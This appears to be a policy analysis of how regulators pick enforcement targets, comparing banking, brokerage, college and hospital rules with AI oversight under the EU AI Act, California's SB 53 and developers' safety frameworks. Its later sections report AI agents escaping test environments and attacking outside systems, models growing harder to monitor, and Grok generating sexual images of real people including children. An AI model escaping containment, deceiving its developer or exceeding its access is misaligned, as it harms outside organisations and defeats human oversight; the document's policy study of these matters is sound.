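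The Federal Reserve's district boundaries have not changed since 1913, although banking has moved. At the end of 2014, the largest banking company in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A bank with assets of $20 billion could therefore rank near the top by size in St Louis and much lower in New York, even if it was run the same way.

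*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) used this quirk to study what supervision achieves. Its effects are normally hard to measure because supervisors spend more time on risky banks, which makes supervision look as if it causes risk. The paper defined a district's top banks as the five largest plus any others close in size to the fifth. Confidential records of supervisors' working hours from 2006 to 2014 showed that top banks received at least twice as many hours as their size, complexity, performance and official risk rating would predict.

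The researchers then matched each top bank with two similar banks that ranked lower in other districts, using data from 1991 to 2014. The top banks had an average rank of 4.3 and their matches 10.6. The groups differed in several ways:

- The top banks' share of loans in trouble was 0.48 percentage points lower, or about a quarter less than at the matched banks.
- They were less than half as likely to have a quarter in which bad loans were among the worst 5% on record.
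- Their profits varied only about 60% as much from quarter to quarter.
- Their average profits were similar, and they grew at least as fast.

The differences were largest in downturns, when bank failures do the most damage. The first result is only marginally statistically significant, but the others are in the same direction. The published version, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), also concludes that closer supervision is associated with less risk and no loss of growth or profitability.

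### Why ranking by size is different

To get off this list, a bank would have to shrink or move its headquarters, and either would usually be more of a burden than the supervision. Of 353 banking companies that were ever among the ten largest in their district, only five moved to another district, mostly because of mergers. Being slightly safer than its neighbour doesn't get a bank off the list, and neither does having a reckless competitor, because neither changes which banks are largest.

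Supervisors also respond to conduct. Banks with the three worst risk ratings received two to three times as many supervisory hours as highly rated ones. A badly run bank could therefore draw supervisors away from others when staff are short, much as a laggard does under a record rule. But the largest banks kept getting extra attention whatever their rating.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from top banks becoming safer. Some of it could have come from lower-ranked banks taking more risk because they knew supervisors were busy elsewhere. Hirtle and colleagues interpret the gap as a benefit of supervision, and it may well be, but a regulator that copied the rule would want to check on the firms just below the line. The results also exclude the largest American banks, which had no comparable lower-ranked banks to match. The largest bank in the comparison had just under $100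 billion in assets.

Most of this supervision happens in private and involves no fine. Supervisors meet managers, examine how the bank measures its risks and tell it to fix problems by a deadline. If it doesn't, they can restrict its growth, issue a public order or impose a fine. This approach is promising for a short-staffed agency like the EU's AI Office. It could rank developers by how much harm their models could do, using a measure such as computing power or number of users, and watch the top few most closely regardless of their conduct, which would affect only whether they were penalized.

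### When everyone makes the same mistake

Banking also shows how firms can protect themselves by failing together. Acharya and Yorulmazer, in a Bank of England working paper, call this the "too many to fail" problem. A healthy bank can buy a single failed bank, but when many fail at once, too few healthy buyers remain, and the regulator does better to rescue some or all of the failed banks. Banks can foresee this, so they have a reason to take the same risks. A strict policy announced in advance may not help, because the regulator will want to abandon it once many banks have failed.

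*Too Many to Fail?* (Brown and Dinç, 2011) studied bank failures in 21 emerging-market countries in the 1990s and found that governments were less likely to close or take over a failing bank when the rest of the banking system was weak. This remained true after accounting for the state of the economy, financial crises and the special treatment of very large banks.

The same logic could apply to an order that takes an AI model off the market. Suppose each of four developers can save 10 by skipping a safety test but would lose 30 if the regulator banned its model. The regulator treats equal offences equally and will not leave customers with fewer than two developers. If one or two developers skip the test, the regulator bans their models and each ends up 20 worse off. If three or four skip it, the regulator bans no models and each developer that skipped the test keeps the 10 it saved.

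Two outcomes are then stable. Everyone may run the test, since a developer that skips it alone loses 20. Everyone may also skip it, since a developer that runs it alone spends 10 and gains nothing. Even with ample staff and perfect evidence, the regulator could be stuck with the second outcome, because it would not want to carry out its threat.

Under a rank rule, a developer is safe if it is a little better than the worst, but when a regulator is unwilling to act against much of the industry, a developer is safe if it is no worse than most of the others. Both situations can leave firms at a mediocre level, but the remedies differ. Adding inspectors does not help if the regulator is unwilling to act. A fine works better than a ban because the model stays on the market, although a regulator would be similarly reluctant to impose a fine large enough to bankrupt several developers.

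A priority list would also help, by the same reasoning as with the taxpayers in Lima. The regulator could announce that it will ban at most two models, starting with A's and skipping any developer that ran the test. That would mean treating developers differently for the same offence, which courts and voters may dislike.

### Looking for outliers among brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees American brokerage firms, singles out firms that are clearly not like the rest. Its Rule 4111, in force since 2022, is aimed at firms that have far more misconduct on record than others of their size. Every year, FINRA does a calculation in three steps:

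1. It counts events in six categories. Two cover completed and pending cases against the firm's brokers, and two cover the same for the firm itself. The fifth covers dismissals and internal investigations over alleged misconduct, and the sixth counts brokers who used to work at firms that FINRA has expelled.
2. It divides each count by the firm's number of brokers.
3. It compares the results with thresholds for the firm's size, using seven size bands.

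FINRA reviews any firm that reaches at least two thresholds and meets some further conditions. It may then restrict the firm's business or order the firm to set aside money that it cannot withdraw without permission. When FINRA proposed the rule, it estimated that 45 to 80 firms, at most about 2% of its members, would have met the test in each year it examined.

If the threshold is 0.3 completed cases per broker, a firm with 12 brokers and four cases is over it, at 0.33. A firm with 18 brokers and five cases is under it, at 0.28, even though it has more cases.

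FINRA's rule is closer to a fixed standard than to a rank rule. FINRA compared firms to choose the thresholds, then wrote them into the rule as numbers. If every brokerage cleaned up its record, FINRA would catch none of them, and if a hundred more got worse, it could catch all hundred, so a firm gains nothing from having a worse rival. The Clean Air Act's limits on toxic pollutants work similarly, except that they are set to match the best performers, while FINRA's thresholds are set to identify the worst.

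A brokerage with twice the usual rate of misconduct may still be below Rule 4111's thresholds, in which case the rule gives it no reason to improve. The firm then has to worry only about FINRA's ordinary disciplinary cases.

Firms can also reduce their score without reducing misconduct. A firm that meets the test for the first time gets one chance to cut enough staff to stop meeting it. It may dismiss its worst brokers, which is part of the test's purpose, but some of them can find work at other brokerages. Six brokers with bad records might put one small firm over a threshold but leave three firms under it if each hired two of them.

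The rule would be hard to transfer to frontier AI in any case. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can say with some confidence what is normal for a firm of a given size. A regulator overseeing four developers, or even ten, could not reliably tell an outlier from a firm at the bottom of the normal range.

### Just below the cut-off at American colleges

A fixed standard removes the protection of having a worse rival, but it gives firms a line to aim for. American colleges are an unusually well-documented example. The federal government calculates the share of each college's borrowers who default on their student loans within about three years of starting repayment. A college can lose access to federal student aid if the rate is 30% or more for three years in a row, or above 40% in a single year. Many colleges could not survive without that aid.

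Colleges hired consultants to keep their default rates down. A consultant can help borrowers move to repayment plans based on their income, which many could afford for years. But it is quicker to persuade them to ask for forbearance, which lets them stop paying for a while as interest builds up. Borrowers in forbearance cannot default, so the college only needs the pause to last until the three-year measurement period ends.

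Suppose 1,000 of a college's former students start repaying their loans and 320 of them would default within three years, a default rate of 32%. If a consultant gets 30 of those 320 to pause their payments until the fourth year, the rate falls to 29%. All 320 may still default eventually, and the 30 who paused will owe more if they do.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined nine of these consultants in *Federal Student Loans* (2018). Five of them, which served about 800 of the roughly 1,300 colleges involved, steered borrowers towards forbearance over options that might have suited them better. Four of the five gave some borrowers inaccurate or incomplete information. The auditors calculated that a typical borrower with $30,000 in loans who spent all three years in forbearance would pay an extra $6,742 in interest.

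Of borrowers who began repaying in 2013, 68% paused payments through forbearance at some point in the first three years, and 20% paused them for 18 months or more. Borrowers with these long pauses defaulted more often in the fourth year, when defaults no longer counted against the college, than in the first three. When the auditors recalculated default rates without the long-pause borrowers who had not defaulted, more than 260 additional colleges had rates high enough to put their aid at risk.

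Forbearance has legitimate uses, and some borrowers would have chosen it without encouragement. But the jump in defaults just after the measurement period is hard to explain if the pauses were mainly helping people recover.

These colleges did settle just on the safe side of the line, but not because they were compared with rivals. They could do so because the government measured one outcome over a fixed period, and consultants could change the timing of that outcome more cheaply than its likelihood. The size of the penalty probably made this worse. A college at 31% faced the full penalty while one at 29% faced none, so a small change in the percentage was worth a great deal of money.

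An AI regulator could create the same incentive by judging a model on its incidents in the first few months after release. A developer might restrict the riskiest features for those months and switch them on afterwards. The auditors suggested that Congress change how the default rate is calculated, supplement it with other measures, or replace it. An AI regulator could similarly combine several measures and keep some test dates secret.

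### Penalising the worst quarter of hospitals

Medicare's Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program began cutting payments in October 2014. It scores each hospital on harms to patients during their stay, such as infections from catheters and complications after surgery. The worst-scoring quarter of hospitals lose 1% of their Medicare payments for the year.

The programme penalises a quarter of hospitals however safe they all become. In the theory of rank rules, firms stay at full compliance only if the regulator exempts those that reach it, and Medicare has no such exemption. But with more than 700 hospitals penalised in a typical year, the presence of one terrible hospital doesn't spare the rest. To avoid the penalty, a hospital has to be better than hundreds of others, and it can't be sure in advance what score it will need.

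Much of the uncertainty comes from chance. Suppose a small hospital performs 300 operations a year, each with a 1% risk of infection. It averages three infections a year, but in nearly one year in five it will have five or more, which makes its infection rate look at least two-thirds worse than it really is. A hospital that performs 3,000 operations with the same risk averages 30 infections, and the chance of its rate looking that much worse is below one in a thousand. As in the earlier formula for noisy rankings, a hospital gains less by improving when its score depends more on luck.

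Patients also differ between hospitals. Rajaram, Chung and colleagues examined the first year's penalties in *Hospital Characteristics Associated With Penalties in the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* (2015). Medicare penalised about 33% of the hospitals that treated the most complex patients and 12% of those that treated the least complex. It also penalised large teaching hospitals unusually often.

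The researchers then gave each hospital a quality score based on its size, accreditations and advanced services. Hospitals with high scores generally did better on other published measures of care. But Medicare penalised 67% of the hospitals with the highest score and 13% of those with the lowest.

Part of the reason is probably that good hospitals treat sicker patients, and Medicare's risk adjustments don't fully account for this. Good hospitals may also look harder for problems. A hospital that scans more patients for blood clots will find clots that another hospital would have missed, which makes it appear more dangerous.

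In *Changes in hospital safety following penalties in the US Hospital Acquired Condition Reduction Program* (2019), Sankaran, Sukul and colleagues tested whether the penalty made hospitals safer by comparing hospitals just on either side of the penalty cutoff. These hospitals had almost the same scores, so which of them lost money was largely a matter of chance. The penalised hospitals went on to have 0.16 fewer harms per 1,000 hospital stays, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The study also found no significant change in deaths or readmissions within 30 days.

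This result suggests that receiving a penalty does not lead poor performers to improve, but it does not test the threat of the penalty. A hospital that narrowly escaped the penalty one year had nearly as much reason to worry about the next year as one that narrowly failed. The comparison would show no difference if both responded by becoming safer, or if both decided that the ranking was too random to be worth the effort.

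## What regulators have done to AI developers so far

The European Union has been able to fine AI developers only since August 2026, whereas Medicare has been penalising hospitals since 2014. So far the EU has mostly asked questions, and its best-known cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic, had not reached a formal investigation by early December. It is too early to see how developers react when a regulator penalises a rival, but other developers can already learn from regulators' choices of whom to question and whom to pursue.

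### Questions for more than 30 companies

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Two days later, Virkkunen said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Some accounts give the date as 1 September, which is when news agencies picked up the story, as in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

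The European Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission wrote to developers that had not published one or had not answered its informal questions. Because this rule set a fixed standard, a developer that had published no summary got a letter regardless of how many others had also failed to publish one, and having a more secretive rival did not protect it.

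But the standard was low. Euractiv notes that many developers had published only sketchy summaries. Under the criteria that Virkkunen described, a developer would not face enforcement over a sketchy summary as long as it also answered its emails. A developer that noticed this would have a reason to publish a sketchy summary instead of a full one. Researchers could check whether developers did this by comparing the detail in summaries published before and after August.

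In March, an AI Office official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including the training-data summary, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

The Commission chose recipients differently for its questions about safety, which went to some developers of the most advanced models. The questions covered how a company stops people, or the AI itself, from stealing the model, how much access it gives outside evaluators, what it does with their advice, and how it monitors a model after release. Virkkunen said some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, likewise reports that the requests went mainly to firms not yet in informal contact with the office.

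Developers of more capable models therefore got the harder questions, much as the largest American banks get the most supervision. The EU's cybersecurity agency also seems to choose by capability, since by 10 September it was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, two of the most capable models.

The exemption for companies in dialogue with the AI Office is harder to defend. Suppose that in the four-developer example, A and D talk to the Office every month, while B and C ignore it. B and C then get formal requests, even though D is the least safe. B can avoid another request by talking to the Office, which takes far less effort than building a more secure place to test its models.

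This may not matter much if the office learns the same facts informally. But the Commission can fine a developer for a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request. Informal conversation carries no such threat, so a developer could be vaguer there at less risk.

The AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had handed over voluntarily to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Being on good terms with the regulator seems to have delayed the formal requests but not prevented them.

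Questioning more than 30 companies takes little effort and shows every developer that officials in Brussels are paying attention. Whether it changes developers' behaviour depends on what the office does with the answers. When the pollution board in Gujarat doubled its inspections without punishing moderate violators more often, pollution hardly fell. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk (2026) describes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three campaign groups ask the Commission to follow up its requests with model evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs staff who can check those declarations.

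### Lighter treatment for developers that sign

The European Commission has also announced a lasting difference in how closely it will watch developers, depending on whether they sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The voluntary code, published in July 2025, sets out how a developer can meet its duties on transparency, copyright and safety. The Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and enforcement that concentrates on whether they follow the code. A developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, such a developer may also face more requests for information and more model evaluations, because the AI Office will know less about what it does.

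This resembles Harrington's record rule in having a light group and a strict group, but a developer chooses its own group by signing or not signing, and it can sign or withdraw at any time, regardless of what inspectors have found. A careless developer that signed would be treated more lightly than a very safe one that refused to sign because it disliked the code's wording.

Suppose following the code costs a developer 10 units a year, and each formal request or evaluation costs it 1. Signatories face one request or evaluation a year, compared with three for developers that haven't signed. Signing then saves a developer 2 units a year whether or not it keeps its promises, so the saving is a reason to sign but not to comply. The developer will comply only if it fears that the AI Office will catch it breaking the code and penalize it.

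The office would gain some enforcement leverage from a small change: taking away a signatory's lighter treatment for five years if it is caught breaking the code. The signatory would then pay another 10 in total. With a one-in-five chance of being caught each year, the expected cost is 2 a year. This isn't enough to justify spending 10, but it adds to the threat of a fine, and the office could make the strict group much stricter.

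Most of the leading Western developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing a chapter helps a developer prove compliance on that subject, so xAI has to show by other means that it complies on transparency and copyright.

The policy protects against a race to the middle in one way, because both signatories and outsiders have to compare themselves with the code and can't defend themselves by pointing to a worse rival. But the office may scrutinize signatories less just because they signed. It has some reason to trust them, since they have published what they intend to do, though publishing intentions is the easiest part of safety.

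OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code, yet they are the two developers closest to a formal investigation by the AI Office. Virkkunen has said that several Chinese companies also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Those requests could reflect the policy of asking non-signatories more questions, but they could equally reflect the practice of writing to companies that were not in informal contact with the office.

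### Pursuing developers that disclosed their own incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken out of a testing environment and gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

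Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The Commission chose these two companies in response to known incidents, not by ranking every developer's safety. This is closer to ranking developers by their accidents, which often picks out one that isn't the worst. A company that watches its test agents closely will also find more break-outs than one that doesn't, just as a hospital that scans more patients finds more blood clots. Outsiders can't be sure that other laboratories' agents behaved any better.

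Developers that the Commission did not pursue might therefore contain their agents more securely, which is what the Commission wants. Or they might look less hard for break-outs and say less about the ones they find.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident now under scrutiny, and in September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported another case. But according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an attack by its agents in May on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Outside researchers published an account of that attack on 11 September, about four months later. OpenAI has not said whether it told the office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

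Suppose an investigation costs a developer 12, and a hidden incident has a one-in-four chance of being discovered. If the developer faces the same investigation whether it reports the incident or is caught hiding it, hiding costs 3 on average and reporting costs 12. Reporting would be cheaper only if getting caught cost more than 48. If the regulator halves the cost for developers that report promptly and fully, that threshold falls to 24.

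If an agent attacks another company, the victim may notice and go public, but if an engineer stops an agent partway through an escape, only the developer's own staff know. Near misses are therefore the incidents developers could most easily stop reporting if they expect to suffer for it. The whistleblower tool launched by the AI Office should help. Its question about how many incidents there have been should help too, because a developer that answers falsely risks a further fine.

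The Commission seems to be pressing for fuller disclosure rather than punishing candour. An incident report doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing under the Code of Practice, and both companies received formal requests after the office found their voluntary documents inadequate. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, had warned in September that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the remedy. But other developers may still think candour is being punished unless the Commission explains what a company gains by reporting well.

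LawAI proposes a safe harbour like aviation's, which protects people who report incidents from sanctions. In a softer version, the AI Office would announce that it will treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and monitor them instead of punishing them. Stafford found that self-reporting can replace deliberate compliance, which is a reason to prefer a narrower protection. Reducing the fine for a reported incident, while still requiring the developer to fix its test environment, would keep most of the benefit without excusing poor containment.

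The cases are also likely to end without a large fine. Before it orders a developer to reduce a risk, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. If those commitments were published, Google, Meta and other developers would learn what the office regards as adequate containment, but they would learn very little from a private settlement that bound two companies.

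Regnier has also reminded developers that the Commission can recall a model "in extreme cases". Cornelißen thinks a recall unlikely, and a regulator would be reluctant to cut businesses off from two of the main suppliers at once. Bank regulators face the same problem, known as "too many to fail". Cornelißen advises project managers to plan for a second provider in case a model disappears from the EU. If more of them did so, a recall would cause less harm and the Commission could impose one more easily, which would make the threat more believable.

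### Does the law cover a model in testing?

Both incidents happened during tests, and the AI Act exempts research activities. Lawyers argued in October that the exemption puts the cases outside the Commission's authority. Euronews raised this dispute in its report on the inquiry, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

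The Act broadly applies to models on the EU market. OpenAI has said it did not intend to release the model mainly responsible for its incident. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model to the public while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that this brings the whole incident within the Act, because the reporting duty covers harm that a model causes indirectly. It adds that exempting everything that happens in a test would be strange, since the Act itself requires adversarial testing. Some legal scholars go further and argue that a model meant for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, though enforcement begins only at launch.

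A second argument is about what counts as a "serious incident". The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote it for finished AI products, and "property" seems to mean physical things, so an attack that only damages computer systems may fall outside it. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts.

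California has a similar problem. Under SB 53, developers have to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The last covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only where this materially increases catastrophic risk, which a developer may find hard to judge. Drawing on LawAI's analysis, the rules compare roughly as follows:

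| What happened | AI Act's own definition | With the Commission's guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model escapes control and someone dies | Report | Report | Report |
| An agent hacks an outside company, with no physical damage | Probably no duty | Probably report | Often no duty |
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Probably no duty | Report | Usually no duty |

These gaps affect developers' incentives more than the choice of target does. A developer that expects the law not to cover internal use can run its riskiest models in-house with weak containment and be careful only with the models it sells. Because this breaks no rule, the developer doesn't need a worse rival to draw enforcement away from it.

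They also make the Commission's choice of first case risky. If it fines OpenAI or Anthropic and the Court of Justice cancels the fine because the Act exempts testing, every developer will learn that the office cannot penalise its tests. Fines against American paper mills led neighbouring mills to cut their pollution, and a defeat in court could have the opposite effect on AI developers. A more routine first case, such as one against a developer that never published its training-data summary, would be easier to win. But the Commission may reasonably decide that attacks on outside companies are too serious to wait for an easier case.

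### Enforcing a developer's own promises in California

California learns little from the incident reports that SB 53 requires. A developer must give the date of an incident, explain why it qualifies, say whether it involved internal use, and describe it briefly and plainly. Large developers also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they decide which assessments to carry out. LawAI points out that a developer can limit what officials learn by examining its risks less thoroughly. A developer that looks harder for problems therefore gives the attorney general more material.

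Governor Newsom's September order asks agencies to recommend a wider definition of reportable incidents. LawAI suggests a list of observable events, including any autonomous cyberattack by a model and any case where a model circumvents its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. It would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. This requirement matters as much as the list, because without it a developer could comply by not looking for incidents.

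In an early public accusation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in February 2026 that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, and that the wording had been ambiguous.

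Whoever was right, other developers could see that a vague framework would make them much harder to accuse than precise promises would. Suppose A promises ten specific safeguards and delivers nine, while D promises to "take appropriate measures" and delivers two. A has broken SB 53, but D probably hasn't. This isn't a rank rule, because the law punishes A without comparing it to anyone, but it still gives developers a reason to promise as little as they can. California could prevent this by setting minimum contents for the frameworks, as the mandatory standards now under discussion might do.

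New York has no comparable record yet, because the RAISE Act is not in force.

### Grok and the pursuit of the worst offender

xAI comes closest to being the D of the four-developer example. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and it undressed them, children included. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

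Regulators reacted quickly. In January 2026 Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, began investigating X, and California's attorney general began investigating xAI and ordered it to stop. The Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that is separate from the AI Act. X restricted the feature that month, before any regulator had penalised it over the images. Decisions have taken much longer, and on 3 December Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome of the Commission's case.

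Sexual images of children are illegal however many other companies produce them, so these authorities could hold X to a fixed legal standard without ranking it against its rivals. But several authorities with limited staff chose the same target. If three regulators can each bring one case a year and all choose D, D faces three cases while B and C face none. Each regulator has a duty to its own public and can't simply leave D to the others. They could still agree that one will lead on the worst case and share its evidence, which would free the others to look at B and C.

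What other companies learn will depend on the reason the Commission gives. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services every year. X has filed three of these assessments, and none mentions Grok as a risk. In one, X called the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it.

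If the Commission accepts this argument, every large platform with a built-in chatbot will have to check its own reports. If the decision instead focuses on how many images there were and how vile they were, a rival with a somewhat lax image generator may see no lesson for itself, because its developers can tell themselves that their product is nothing like Grok. State-owned companies in China changed most when regulators punished a company similar to them, and few companies would admit to being similar to xAI. A regulator can therefore pursue the worst offender without adopting a rank rule, as long as it bases the case on a failing others share.

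### Industry standards and an outright ban

One lawsuit over Grok's images accuses xAI of failing to implement "industry-standard guardrails", according to Vergnolle. This compares a developer with ordinary practice instead of with the worst firm, so having one much worse competitor doesn't help it. But it would benefit if other competitors got worse too, because that would lower the standard.

If ordinary practice is the midpoint between the two middle developers' safety scores, then scores of 80, 60, 55 and 30 for A, B, C and D put it at 57.5, and C falls slightly short. If B and C both drop to 40, ordinary practice also drops to 40, and C meets it despite being less safe than before. D's shortfall shrinks from 27.5 to 10, although D hasn't improved.

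American courts can find a company negligent even if it followed its industry's usual practice. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, although most of the industry didn't provide them either. A court could treat AI developers the same way, but a claimant would have to show what a careful developer would do, which is harder than showing that a competitor was more careful.

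The complaint also affects how to interpret other developers' behaviour since January. If such guardrails really were standard, most of xAI's rivals already had them, and a rival that left its image rules unchanged would be like A, which already complied. A developer that relaxed its rules during 2026 but still allowed much less than Grok had would be a warning sign. Something similar may have happened in accounting, where American companies that copied a rival's tricks, if any did, seem to have copied mild ones rather than the worst.

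An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. It sets a fixed standard, because a tool that undresses people without their consent is illegal even if every competitor sells one. Claimants don't have to show what the industry usually does, and developers can't lower the standard by all becoming less careful. The ban also applies to small apps, which aren't subject to the duties that the Digital Services Act places on very large platforms.

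Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another prohibition before it had finished enforcing its existing rules. That complaint is fair for Grok, since the images of children were already illegal. The ban could do more about the makers of less notorious tools, whose legal position was less clear, but only if authorities bring cases against them. If authorities spend the next two years on Grok alone, the maker of an app that produces a hundred such images a week will be as safe from prosecution as before the ban.

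## Whether AI developers measure their safety against one another

Some developers compare themselves with their rivals even when no regulator prompts them to. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a safety framework that sets out what the company will do before it trains or releases a dangerous model. Both frameworks contain rules that depend on how careful other developers are. It is less clear whether the companies act on those comparisons, and some of their actions suggest that they do not.

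### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the more dangerous a model's abilities, the stronger its safeguards must be. In April 2025 the company added an exception, which drew criticism at the time, as Fortune (2025) reported. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", OpenAI wrote. It set itself four conditions:

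- It must first confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed.
- It must announce publicly that it is making an adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

Taken alone, the last condition would allow OpenAI to be merely not the worst. In the four-developer example, D releases a model at 30, so A could drop from 80 to 31 and still be more protective than D. Only the third condition guards against this, and its strength depends on the kind of harm.

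Suppose D's model has no safeguards and gives criminals a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and A's model would give them the same chance without its safeguards. If the same criminals would use whichever model they could get, the risk is 5% whatever A does, so A can honestly conclude that its safeguards achieve nothing. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, a second model without safeguards adds a separate 5% chance of catastrophe, and the total rises to almost 10%. The exception is therefore easier to justify for misuse than for accidents.

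Even for misuse, the reasoning can keep safeguards weak across a whole industry. If B and C follow A, criminals can choose among four weakly guarded models. Even if D then strengthened its safeguards, the risk would not fall, and each of the other developers could still show that its own model added no risk.

OpenAI may remove the exception. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the page that contains the exception.

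### How one careless rival can release Anthropic from a promise

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as the research organisation GovAI explains in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead makes promises that depend on its competitors:

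| What competitors are doing | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| None will soon have a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic has or is about to have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All those with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay until it can |
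| One has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| One has a comparable model and weak safeguards | Nothing specific |

In this policy, a highly capable model is one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress.

The third row pulls Anthropic up towards the best developer. The second applies only if *every* competitor with such a model is careful. If all four developers have one, with A, B and C at 80 and D at 30, D alone releases A from the promise. Under a rank rule, a laggard protects the others by drawing the regulator's penalty, but here it frees A even if no regulator exists.

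This gives a regulator a reason to target the worst developer. If the regulator brings D up to standard or takes D's model off the market, A's promise applies again, so action against the worst firm would make the best one safer. A fine would not have this effect if D paid it and changed nothing.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the danger depends on the whole industry. If it paused alone, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It concedes in the policy that this hasn't happened yet. According to Semafor, one executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if somebody else has already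 released one.

That objection fairly describes what Anthropic has promised, though the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Anthropic has also made the excuse awkward to use. It must admit in its risk reports when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. But Anthropic still decides whether its competitors are careless, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that they are.

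In its February 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind warned that its use of the protections it recommended might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under Meta's framework from the same month, a risk counted as critical only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, which is harder to show once a competitor's model can do the same. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing competitors.

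xAI hardly needs an exception for careless rivals. The same index found no procedure at xAI that connects crossing a danger threshold to a decision about release, so its thresholds don't bind it in the first place.

### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU's code

Under the EU's Code of Practice, which most leading Western developers have signed, a signatory can do less work on a new model, for instance by skipping an independent outside evaluation, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already gone through the full assessment. To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on tests of dangerous abilities and must not differ in other ways that could make it riskier.

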